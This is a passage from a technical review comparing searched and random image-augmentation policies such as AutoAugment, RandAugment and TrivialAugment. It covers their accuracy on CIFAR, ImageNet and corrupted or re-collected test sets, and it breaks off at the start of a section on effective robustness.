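| RandAugment | 97.12 ± 0.14 | 83.10 ± 0.32 | – | 98.06 ± 0.04 |
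| UniformAugment | 97.46 ± 0.14 | 83.08 ± 0.27 | 79.74 ± 0.15 | – |
| TrivialAugment, standard ranges | 97.46 ± 0.09 | 83.54 ± 0.12 | 79.99 ± 0.16 | 98.05 ± 0.02 |
| TrivialAugment, wide ranges | 97.46 ± 0.06 | 84.33 ± 0.17 | 79.86 ± 0.19 | 98.11 ± 0.03 |

On CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 with the smaller network, the two searched policies and the untuned random ones are too close to separate. The one large difference is on CIFAR-100 with the larger network, where TrivialAugment with wide ranges beats Fast AutoAugment by 1.06 points and AutoAugment by 1.42. Most of that advantage comes from the ranges, because with standard ranges TrivialAugment leads Fast AutoAugment by only 0.27 points. The searches could not select such strong distortions, so this is mainly evidence that people had set the search limits too low.

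RandAugment scored below its published results by 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, 0.20 on CIFAR-100 and 0.24 on SVHN core, and Müller and Hutter couldn't close the gap by changing the setup. On CIFAR-10, its interval overlaps with that of default augmentation.

The shortfall is more likely to come from an undocumented detail of training than from the CIFAR-10 setting of M = 5, which leaves the four colour-strength operations without effect on a literal reading of the scale. The shortfall was just as large on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, where the published settings are M = 14 and M = 9. The original SVHN training code isn't available to check. The longer ImageNet run in *Sample-aware RandAugment* beat the published score, so not all of RandAugment's published results are too high.

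Poorly chosen settings don't seem to be the problem either. For a Wide-ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10, Müller and Hutter tried all 90 combinations of RandAugment's N and M on the real task. The best reached 96.42 ± 0.09% accuracy, compared with 96.38 ± 0.10% for AutoAugment and 96.62 ± 0.09% for TrivialAugment. Using one magnitude for every image may be worse than using a mixture, whatever that magnitude is.

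They also matched the conditions of Adversarial AutoAugment, which trains on eight altered copies of each image at once. With eight copies, TrivialAugment did about as well:

| Dataset and network | Adversarial AutoAugment (%) | TrivialAugment, wide (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.10 ± 0.15 | 98.04 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake | 98.15 ± 0.12 | 98.12 ± 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 84.51 ± 0.18 | 84.62 ± 0.14 |
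| CIFAR-100, Shake-Shake | 85.90 ± 0.15 | 86.02 ± 0.13 |

TrivialAugment gained 0.58 points on CIFAR-10 with the Wide-ResNet just by switching to eight copies. The copies are therefore probably why Adversarial AutoAugment appears to beat other searched methods, with its learned policy adding little or nothing.

### Newer searched methods

Both searched and random methods have improved since AutoAugment. *Sample-aware RandAugment*, from 2025, lists results for about a dozen searched methods. The best of them for a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is MADAug, which uses validation images to adapt its policy to each training image and reaches 97.9% accuracy. TrivialAugment reaches 97.46% and Sample-aware RandAugment 97.67%.

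The lead disappears on CIFAR-100. With the same network, the best searched method reaches 84.54%, Sample-aware RandAugment 84.64% and TrivialAugment 84.33%. With a Shake-Shake network, TrivialAugment has the highest figure in the list, 86.19%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best searched and search-free results under comparable settings are 78.30% and 78.31%. With ResNet-200, search is slightly ahead, at 81.32% compared with 81.11%. Most of these numbers come from each method's own paper, so a gap of 0.2 points between papers means little.

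RandAugment's benefit is much larger on some newer types of network. In *Sample-aware RandAugment*, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 69.30% to 73.76% for DeiT-Tiny and from 74.71% to 78.83% for Swin-Tiny, both vision transformers. Because augmentation matters so much for these networks, a well-searched policy might gain more on them than on ResNet-50, but the paper's comparison for them includes no searched policy.

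### Cases where search or learning kept an edge

In object detection, a network has to find each object in a photograph, draw a box around it and name it. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards correct labels and well-placed boxes. On COCO, a standard detection dataset, Cubuk and colleagues report these scores:

| Network | Baseline | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
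| ResNet-101 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.1 |
| ResNet-200 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 41.9 |

AutoAugment's lead over RandAugment in object detection is small and may not come from the search. AutoAugment's detection version includes operations that alter the contents of individual bounding boxes, while RandAugment used only its ordinary list of operations. The AutoAugment search took about 15,000 GPU-hours, whereas RandAugment's developers tried six magnitudes. Still, detection seems to need more tuning than classification, since Müller and Hutter report that TrivialAugment doesn't work for detection without it.

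The other case is a small training set. Cubuk and colleagues extended RandAugment to learn how often to pick each operation. With 14 operations and two steps, there are 28 probabilities to learn. The program starts with equal probabilities and uses gradients to adjust them according to how well the network classifies distorted held-out images, which is a form of density matching. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

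| Training images and network | Flips and crops | RandAugment | Learned probabilities | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000, Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| 4,000, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 83.5 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| 50,000, Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 94.9 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| 50,000, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.1 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

Learning the probabilities helped in all four rows. The largest gain over plain RandAugment was 0.6 points, with 4,000 images and the larger network, where AutoAugment gained 0.9 points. This learning method has to apply all 14 operations to every image at each step, which its developers thought would take too much computation for large images. They also tried adjusting the probabilities by their estimated effect on validation loss after one more training step, as DADA does, but consistently got negative results.

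If searched policies really do have an advantage when there are few training images, it would matter to people with unusual data, who often have little of it. But this evidence comes from one dataset of ordinary photographs, and AutoAugment's policy came from a search on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### Do proxy tasks hold search back?

One explanation for the small gap is that searches run on small proxy tasks, whose best policies may not suit the full task. RandAugment argues that small proxies fail systematically. A year earlier, Cubuk and colleagues, several of whom also worked on RandAugment, had written in the AutoAugment paper that their policies didn't seem sensitive to the choice of 4,000 training images for the CIFAR-10 search.

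In experiments on CIFAR-10, Cubuk and colleagues found that the best distortion magnitude rose steadily with network width and training-set size, across seven widths and eight sizes.

RandAugment's tuned settings only partly fit this pattern. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 did best with M = 9 and the more accurate EfficientNet-B5 with M = 17. But on CIFAR-10, the best value was nearly the same for a Wide-ResNet-28-2 (M = 4) and one five times as wide (M = 5).

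On SVHN, the best distortion magnitude was lower with more training data. It was 9 for both networks with the 73,000 core images, and fell to 5 for the narrow network and 7 for the wide one when the 531,000 extra images were added. The drop can't be attributed to dataset size alone, because the extra images are easier and the weight decay and training length also changed. It does show that a larger training set doesn't always need stronger augmentation.

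Proxies don't seem to be the main problem with searched policies. AutoAugment does fall further behind RandAugment as EfficientNets grow, which is what a proxy problem would predict, but on CIFAR-10 the two tie with PyramidNet, which is very different from the small network used in the search. Searching on the full training set improved DADA by only 0.08 points and made Faster AutoAugment worse. When Müller and Hutter tuned RandAugment exhaustively on the real network and dataset, it did no better than AutoAugment's proxy policy.

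AutoAugment's lead with 4,000 images fits the proxy explanation, because the training set matches the one used in the search. So searching on a proxy probably makes searched policies somewhat less effective, especially on large ImageNet models. But a misleading proxy can only explain why searched policies don't do better, not why TrivialAugment does just as well without any tuning.

### Does variety do most of the work?

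If most of the benefit comes from showing the network many different versions of each image, a random policy should do nearly as well as a searched one. Cubuk and colleagues tested the effect of variety by giving RandAugment random subsets of its 14 operations. They trained a Wide-ResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-10 with N = 3 and M = 4, and left out flips, crops and Cutout so that nothing else added variety. Median validation accuracy rose as the subsets grew, and even subsets of two operations improved accuracy by more than one point on average.

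Part of this rise may come from a few especially helpful operations rather than from variety. Rotate and the two shears helped far more than the others, and larger subsets are more likely to include them. A random pair contains at least one of the three about 40% of the time, and a random set of seven about 90%. Rotate improved even small subsets and made their results less variable, while Posterize lowered accuracy at every subset size. The choice of operations matters when there are few of them. With the full list, each image has a good chance of getting a useful operation, so a search has less to improve.

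In *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly by applying each augmentation once to the whole training set and then training on the altered images without further changes. The network saw distorted images, but no more distinct images than it would without augmentation. For almost every augmentation, accuracy fell below that of a network trained on the original images. A few versions of cropping improved accuracy, but by less than the standard error. Distortion that adds no new images therefore seems to be useless or harmful, at least on CIFAR-10.

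Their results for flips support the same conclusion. If a program mirrors every image every time, the network never sees the originals, so switching the mirroring off partway through training gives it a full set of new images. With good timing, this gave higher accuracy than the usual practice of mirroring half the images throughout training.

### Affinity and diversity

Variety can't be the only thing that matters, because replacing pictures with random noise would supply any amount of it. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues therefore use two measures. Affinity is high if a network trained on unaltered images can still recognize the altered ones:

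affinity = A(m, D′_val) / A(m, D_val)

Here m is a network trained without the augmentation, D_val is a set of validation images, D′_val is the same set after the augmentation has altered each image once, and A is accuracy. If the network classifies 90% of the original images correctly and 72% of the altered ones, affinity is 72/90 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the augmentation doesn't change the network's accuracy, even if it changes the pixels a lot.

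Diversity compares two networks at the end of training:

diversity = E[L_train on D′_train] / E[L_train on D_train]

Diversity is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation, divided by that of a network trained without it. If these losses are 0.03 and 0.01, diversity is 3. The idea is that more varied data are harder to fit.

The loss ratio, however, measures difficulty, which does not always come from variety. TrivialAugment's blank squares, for example, raise the training loss because no network can identify what they originally showed, but they add nothing useful. Measuring diversity also takes a lot of computation, because each augmentation needs its own training run, which takes as long as measuring its test accuracy directly. The loss after ten epochs is a reasonable substitute because it correlates well with the final value.

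Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured the affinity and diversity of 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and more than 220 on ImageNet, most of them single operations. Neither measure predicted accuracy well by itself. Cutout and a 45-degree rotation applied to half the images both had affinity below 0.83, but each raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than two points. At a given level of one measure, accuracy generally rose with the other.

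A 60-degree rotation shows the trade-off. Suppose affinity is 0.4 when the program rotates every image. If it rotates a share p of them instead, affinity falls in a straight line as p rises:

affinity(p) = 1 − p(1 − 0.4)

At p = 0.5 this gives 0.7. In the actual experiment, affinity also fell linearly as p went from 10% to 90%, but accuracy peaked somewhere in between, where the rotations added new views without making up most of the training data.

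Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared pairs of augmentations and found that the one that gave higher accuracy also had higher affinity, higher diversity or both in 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet. This test is easy to pass, since 75% of pairs would pass even if both measures were unrelated to accuracy and to each other. If stronger distortion always lowered affinity and raised diversity, every pair would pass, because each augmentation would be ahead on one measure. A stricter test would count only the pairs in which one augmentation is ahead on both.

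*DivAug* (2021) found that affinity and diversity conflict to some extent across several automated methods. It also found that accuracy gains generally increased with a different, variance-based measure of diversity. Its developers suspect that some compromise between affinity and diversity is best, but they left finding it to future work.

For comparing searched and random policies, another of the measures in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation* is more convenient because it requires no training. It is the entropy of the altered image X′ given the original X:

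H(X′ | X) = −E_X [ Σ p(x′ | X) log p(x′ | X) ]

Entropy is highest when a policy has many possible outcomes and all are equally likely. It doesn't measure whether those outcomes are useful. The table gives an upper bound on each policy's entropy, calculated with natural logarithms and ignoring flips, crops and random directions.

| Policy | Calculation | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment, 25 sub-policies | log 100 | 4.6 |
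| RandAugment, N = 2 | log 14² | 5.3 |
| TrivialAugment | log 14 + (11/14) log 31 | 5.3 |
| RandAugment, N = 3 | log 14³ | 7.9 |

By this measure, AutoAugment's policy offers less variety than random policies that keep making new draws. A random policy that is drawn once and then fixed has the same upper limit of 4.6 if it also has 25 sub-policies, yet such policies did about half a point worse than the searched one on CIFAR-10. Search seems to help when a policy can hold only a few sub-policies, because it avoids including poor ones. Random policies that keep making new draws may make up for their poor draws with greater variety.

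The affinities that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, since AutoAugment's was higher than RandAugment's. They also point out that every search over AutoAugment's operations starts with a reasonable level of affinity and diversity, because people had already ruled out extreme distortions such as rotations beyond 30 degrees. Random policies that use the same operations therefore share much of what makes a searched policy good.

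### A theoretical account from 2026

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derive a similar trade-off mathematically. They start from a known limit on the generalization gap, the difference between a network's expected loss on new data and its loss on the training data:

|gap| ≤ √( (2R² / n) · I(S; W) )

Here n is the number of training examples, R limits how widely the loss can vary, S is the training set and W is the network's learned weights. I(S; W) is the mutual information between S and W, which measures how much the weights reveal about the training examples. It is high when a network has memorized its training images. Reducing it to a quarter halves the limit.

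With augmentation, the limit has three parts. The first grows as the augmented data become less like the original data, a change that also lowers affinity. The second depends on how much information the weights contain about the original training examples, and the third on how sensitive training is to the particular augmentations drawn. Bouyahia and colleagues connect all three to the greatest change that any allowed transformation can make to an input. Increasing this maximum makes the training data harder to memorize but less realistic, so a moderate value gives the best balance.

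This supports tuning the overall strength of augmentation. It gives no reason to expect much from tuning each operation separately, though it doesn't rule out a benefit. The experiments apply small rotations and shifts to MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, so their augmentations are far simpler than the policies compared here.

The largest change a random policy can make to an image is also a crude description of that policy. TrivialAugment's wide ranges allow very large changes, pushing about one CIFAR image in 220 out of the frame, yet they raised accuracy on CIFAR-100. How often a policy uses its strongest distortions probably matters more than how strong they can get.

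## Accuracy on corrupted images

AutoAugment selects policies for their accuracy on clean images, but networks trained with them also make fewer mistakes on noisy, blurred and foggy test images. The size of this benefit is less certain beyond the usual benchmarks, because several of AutoAugment's operations resemble the corruptions in those benchmarks.

### Mean corruption error

Researchers often combine the results for different corruptions into one number, the mean corruption error (mCE). Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, define it as

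mCE = (1/K) Σₖ [ Σₛ E(f, k, s) / Σₛ E(f₀, k, s) ]

where E(f, k, s) is the error of network f on corruption k at severity s, f₀ is a baseline network and K is the number of corruptions. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so the baseline scores 100 and lower is better.

Take two of the corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C, with errors averaged over the five severities:

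| Corruption | Baseline error (%) | AutoAugment error (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.54 |
| Pixelation | 26.8 | 29.3 | 1.09 |

The mCE over these two is the average ratio, about 0.81, or 81 on the usual scale. The average error falls from 18.4% to 17.4%, a ratio of 0.94. mCE improves more because halving a small error counts as much as halving a large one.

An mCE also depends on the baseline. Yin and colleagues used an ordinary Wide-ResNet as theirs for CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, the convention is to divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so an ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 81 instead of 100. Scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

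### AutoAugment, noise and adversarial training

Yin and colleagues compared AutoAugment with two other ways of making a network robust. Gaussian noise augmentation adds a random amount to every pixel of each training image. Adversarial training makes small changes to each image that are calculated to cause mistakes, and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast sub-policies because the test corruptions include changes to brightness and contrast. The table shows accuracy in percent for a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with the mCE in the last row.

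| Test images | Baseline | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 92.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
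| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. Gaussian noise augmentation raised average accuracy by more than five points but barely changed the mean corruption error (mCE), because it more than doubled the error on contrast and nearly tripled it on fog. Adversarial training also raised average accuracy, but it had a worse mCE than the baseline and lowered clean accuracy by nine points.

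AutoAugment's gain was about nine points on corrupted images but less than one point on clean ones, so the network probably didn't just become a better classifier in general. Results from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, support this. They tested Cutout and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes the labels. Averaged over four types of network, both methods lowered clean error on CIFAR-10 but raised error on CIFAR-10-C:

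| Augmentation | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 5.4 | 29.0 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 5.0 | 26.0 |

CutMix and AutoAugment had the same clean error, but AutoAugment's corruption error was more than four points lower, so the kind of distortion used in training appears to affect accuracy on corrupted images.

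On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and tested it on 12 of the 15 corruptions, leaving out motion blur, snow and frost for software reasons. They applied the corruptions in memory instead of using the published ImageNet-C files, whose JPEG compression can alter fine distortions such as noise. AutoAugment raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 58.8%. Accuracy fell only on zoom blur, from 36.6% to 34.0%. Accuracy on pixelation, the exception on CIFAR-10-C, rose by almost ten points, so pixelation isn't a consistent weakness of AutoAugment.

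Gaussian noise augmentation came close to AutoAugment, with an average accuracy of 57.4%, but three of the 12 tests were noise corruptions, including Gaussian noise. On the other nine, average accuracy was 53.5% for the baseline, 53.7% for Gaussian noise augmentation and 58.9% for AutoAugment. Training on noise helped almost only on noisy images, while AutoAugment helped on a wider range of corruptions.

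### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues explain these differences by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, which look like regular light and dark stripes. Low frequencies are wide stripes that carry gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground. High frequencies are narrow stripes that carry fine detail and texture. A Fourier heat map shows which of these patterns disrupt a network:

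1. Choose a frequency (i, j), which sets the width and direction of the stripes.
2. Make an image U containing only that pattern, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1.
3. Add the pattern to a test image X to get X + r·v·U, where v is a fixed strength and r is randomly 1 or −1. Each colour channel gets its own r.
4. Repeat this for many test images, and measure the network's error.
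5. Colour the point (i, j) on the map according to this error, then go back to step 1 for the next frequency. Low frequencies are at the centre of the map and high ones at the edges.

On CIFAR-10, v was 4. If that applies to each colour channel separately, a typical pixel changes by 4/32 = 0.125 of the full range, or about 32 of the 255 levels. The pattern is visible but doesn't hide the object.

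The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest ones. In a related test with noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error of the other two networks. On ImageNet, AutoAugment's map had the largest area of low error around the centre, which means that the network made relatively few errors at low and middle frequencies.

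Yin and colleagues argue that training with noise makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. This helps with noise and many kinds of blur, which mainly affect fine detail, but makes the network vulnerable to fog and low contrast, which mainly affect broad patterns. To test this, they put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network trained without noise. Much as with noise augmentation, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 91.6% on pixelation and fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog.

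Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, found a similar trade-off with another method. They penalized abrupt changes between neighbouring values in the network's first layer to discourage the network from using fine texture. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, average error fell from 40.9% to 35.9%, but error on clean images rose from 11.8% to 14.8% and results on low-frequency corruptions got worse. To address this, they averaged the predictions of two networks, one specialized for high frequencies and the other for low frequencies.

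A single network trained with AutoAugment seems to avoid most of this tradeoff, since its accuracy improved on both noise and fog. Yin and colleagues credit the policy's variety of operations. That's plausible, but they tested only one varied policy, and the network was still less robust than the baseline at some frequencies.

Frequency is also a poor guide to which training distortions will help with low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Training on it made the network more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their content at low frequencies. The noise also looks very different from fog, which forms a coherent haze over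 the scene.

### Searched and random policies on the same corruptions

Hendrycks and colleagues compared AutoAugment with a random policy that used the same operations. They removed Contrast, Color, Brightness, Sharpness and Cutout from both to keep the training distortions separate from the test corruptions. The random policy draws new operations and magnitudes for every image, so it is closer to UniformAugment than to RandAugment, which uses a single tuned magnitude. The CIFAR figures are for a Wide-ResNet-40-2 and the ImageNet figures are for a ResNet-50.

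| Training | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 26.9 | 53.3 | 80.6 | 23.9 |
| AutoAugment | 23.9 | 49.6 | 72.7 | 22.8 |
| Random policy | 17.0 | 43.6 | 76.1 | 23.6 |
| AugMix | 11.2 | 35.9 | 68.4 | 22.4 |

The random policy was much better on the CIFAR sets, but the searched policy, AutoAugment, was better on ImageNet-C. AutoAugment did at least as well as the random policy on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, although nearly a third of its overall lead came from pixelation.

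Removing operations may have hurt the searched policy more on CIFAR-10, where Color and Brightness were among its most common operations. But this explains at most part of its higher error. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports 19.4% error on CIFAR-10-C for the same type of network, trained with the same settings and apparently with all of AutoAugment's operations. That is lower than 23.9% but still higher than the random policy's 17.0%. The random policy's greater variety could explain the remaining difference, but then it's unclear why that policy did worse on ImageNet-C. These experiments therefore don't show a general advantage for either searched or random policies on corrupted images.

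AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same paper, performed best on all three benchmarks. It also chooses operations at random. It sends each image through three short chains of operations, blends the results with one another and with the original, and adds a loss that encourages similar predictions for different versions of the same image. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the loss alone reduced the random policy's error from 17.0% to 14.7%, and adding blending alone reduced it to 13.1%. The way training uses the altered images can therefore matter as much as theוchoice of operations.

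The evidence for RandAugment is less direct. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports large gains on ImageNet-C, but both its baseline and its improved network used RandAugment, so RandAugment does not explain the gains.

Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, trained a Wide-ResNet-28-4 five times per setting and tested it on 19 corruptions. TrivialAugment raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 73.0% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10, from 45.5% to 64.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 22.3% to 31.7% on Tiny ImageNet. An untuned random policy can therefore bring large gains. However, the experiment did not include AutoAugment, and TrivialAugment's operations include Brightness and Contrast, which are also test corruptions.

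### Do the operations resemble the test corruptions?

Mintun and colleagues argue that removing operations with the same names as test corruptions isn't enough, because an operation with a different name can produce similar images. For example, Solarize inverts pixels above a threshold and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, but both can put bright spots in a picture. A network that does well on impulse noise because it trained with Solarize may not improve on corruptions that look like neither.

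To measure such similarity, they used a network trained only with flips and crops. Let g(x) be the values in its last hidden layer for image x. They describe a transformation t, which can be an augmentation or a corruption, by how much it changes these values on average:

F(t) = average over images of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

The minimal sample distance is then the distance between a corruption's average effect and the closest of many augmentations drawn from a policy:

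distance = minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖ F(a) − average F(c) ‖

where c ranges over random versions of the corruption. They used 100 images, 100 versions of each corruption and 100,000 sampled augmentations.

The measure uses the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, training images received either impulse noise or motion blur, and error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images had it. A varied policy can therefore prepare a network for many corruptions even if it rarely produces images similar to each one.

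Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with all 512 possible subsets of nine operations. Smaller distances went with lower error on CIFAR-10-C, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90), while the other three corruptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

Their finding that horizontal shifts help with motion blur applies less to the policies compared here, because their training programs sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of an image, which looks like a blur. AugMix also overlays copies, while AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment shift the whole picture once.

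Next they built two new test sets, CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions unlike the standard ones. They started with 30 candidates, including ripples, sparkles and checkerboards, and chose the ten furthest from the standard corruptions. They set the new corruptions' strengths so that an ordinary network had about the same average error on the old and new sets. They chose the selection method before looking at results for any augmentation policy. The table gives error in percent.

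| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.0 | 27.1 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square part of each image, lost most of its advantage on the new ImageNet set. AutoAugment kept about four fifths of its gain on CIFAR-10 and two thirds of its smaller gain on ImageNet. Its error increased less than that of any other augmentation method tested, which is some evidence that its benefits aren't specific to the standard benchmark.

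However, AutoAugment's ImageNet result depends heavily on two of the ten new corruptions. One is a speckled noise that resembles impulse noise despite the large measured distance between them. The other is a checkerboard of blocked-out squares, which Mintun and colleagues suggest may resemble the empty areas left by AutoAugment's geometric operations. Without these two, error is 57.3% with AutoAugment and 57.4% with default training. Some of the new corruptions may still resemble AutoAugment's operations even though they differ from the old corruptions.

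Removing brightness and contrast, as Yin and colleagues did, therefore only partly answers the objection. The CIFAR-10 policy still included many Equalize and AutoContrast operations. Both change contrast, which may be why accuracy on the contrast corruption rose by 13 points. Sharpness, which can blur an image at low settings, may have helped with the blur corruptions. The largest gain was 31 points, on impulse noise, and Solarize could have contributed to it. Hendrycks and colleagues removed more operations, including Sharpness, but kept Equalize, AutoContrast and Solarize.

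Removing operations also means testing a weaker policy than the one people use. AutoAugment's gain on CIFAR-10-C fell from 7.6 points to 3.0 when Mintun and colleagues removed the overlapping operations. The drop could be due to losing operations that imitate the test corruptions or to losing useful variety. Testing the complete policy on corruptions unlike those in CIFAR-10-C is more informative, provided they are also unlike the policy's own operations.

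*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test for TrivialAugment. The table shows percent accuracy on the standard corruptions and on C-bar corruptions, using the best of three runs.

| Dataset | Standard, baseline | Standard, TrivialAugment | C-bar, baseline | C-bar, TrivialAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.6 | 87.1 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
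| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 65.0 | 46.7 | 58.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 24.7 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 37.4 |

TrivialAugment's gain shrank from 15.6 to 13.8 points on CIFAR-10, from 16.9 to 12.0 on CIFAR-100 and from 15.0 to 6.4 on Tiny ImageNet. Some of the original gain probably came from augmentations that resemble the standard corruptions, but a substantial part remains.

In the same experiments, resemblance between the augmentations and the test corruptions mattered more when training also added noise and erased random rectangles. On CIFAR-10, adding both to TrivialAugment raised accuracy by 4.6 points on the standard corruptions but only 1.9 on the dissimilar ones. Siedel and colleagues had kept every type of noise found in the test sets out of training, so the standard benchmark was not a fair guide to unfamiliar corruptions even without exact matches.

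Someone who expects foggy photographs should want training images that look foggy. Resemblance between training images and test corruptions becomes a problem when a benchmark score is used to measure robustness to corruptions that nobody has anticipated. A broad policy is a reasonable choice for unanticipated corruptions, since some exposure to the right distortion seems to matter more than frequent exposure. When Mintun and colleagues trained only on the AugMix images closest to the test corruptions, accuracy rose by about one point. Training only on the least similar images lowered it by about five.

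### Results from 2025 and 2026

By 2025, TrivialAugment was a strong starting point for corruption robustness but not the best method by itself. According to Siedel and colleagues, NoisyMix was the leading method for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. NoisyMix combines AugMix with noise and blends different training images. On CIFAR-10-C, it reached 92.4% accuracy in their rerun, compared with 87.1% for TrivialAugment. NoisyMix's extra loss requires three versions of every image, so training takes more than twice as long.

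Siedel and colleagues combined TrivialAugment with artificially generated images and style transfer, which repaints a training image with the colours and textures of a painting. With noise and random erasing added and 600 epochs of training, accuracy was 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 92.8% for NoisyMix trained for the same time. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy was 71.6% with TrivialAugment, generated images and style transfer together, and 63.7% without TrivialAugment. TrivialAugment alone, which takes far less computation than style transfer, reached 65.9%.

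*Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024) supplements policies such as AutoAugment and TrivialAugment by adding wave patterns like those in Fourier heat maps to the training images. The aim is to cover distortions that these policies miss.

Weakening the labels of badly distorted images, as *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* proposed, doesn't seem to help TrivialAugment. In label-smoothing experiments, Siedel and colleagues found that mild weakening made no clear difference, but a stronger version lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 87.1% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.0% to 26.4% on Tiny ImageNet. They suggest that uncertain labels make it harder for a network to learn that a strong distortion leaves the class unchanged.

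The gains may be smaller for networks pretrained on a large dataset. With TrivialAugment, noise and random erasing, a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet gained about 16 points of accuracy on corrupted images. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet gained about three, from 54.6% to 57.7%, though the two networks differ in more than pretraining. Even without these augmentations, the transformer was far more accurate than the Wide-ResNet with them.

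Some newer policies, such as Ctrl-A, have no reported results on corrupted images. Cutout and CutMix improved clean accuracy but raised error on corrupted images, so Ctrl-A's small advantage over TrivialAugment on clean images may not carry over to corrupted ones.

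## Accuracy on re-collected test sets

Most networks are less accurate on re-collected test sets such as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 than on the originals, but networks with higher accuracy on the originals usually do better on the re-collected sets too. An augmentation policy that raises accuracy on the original test set will therefore tend to raise it on the re-collected one, even if the policy does not specifically improve robustness to distribution shift.

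### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues separate this carried-over gain from any further gain. They plot the clean and shifted accuracy of many ordinary networks, fit a line β through the points, and define the effective robustness of a network f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is clean accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set, and β(acc₁(f)) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

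On ImageNetV2, for example, Recht and colleagues found that accuracy in percent roughly follows

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

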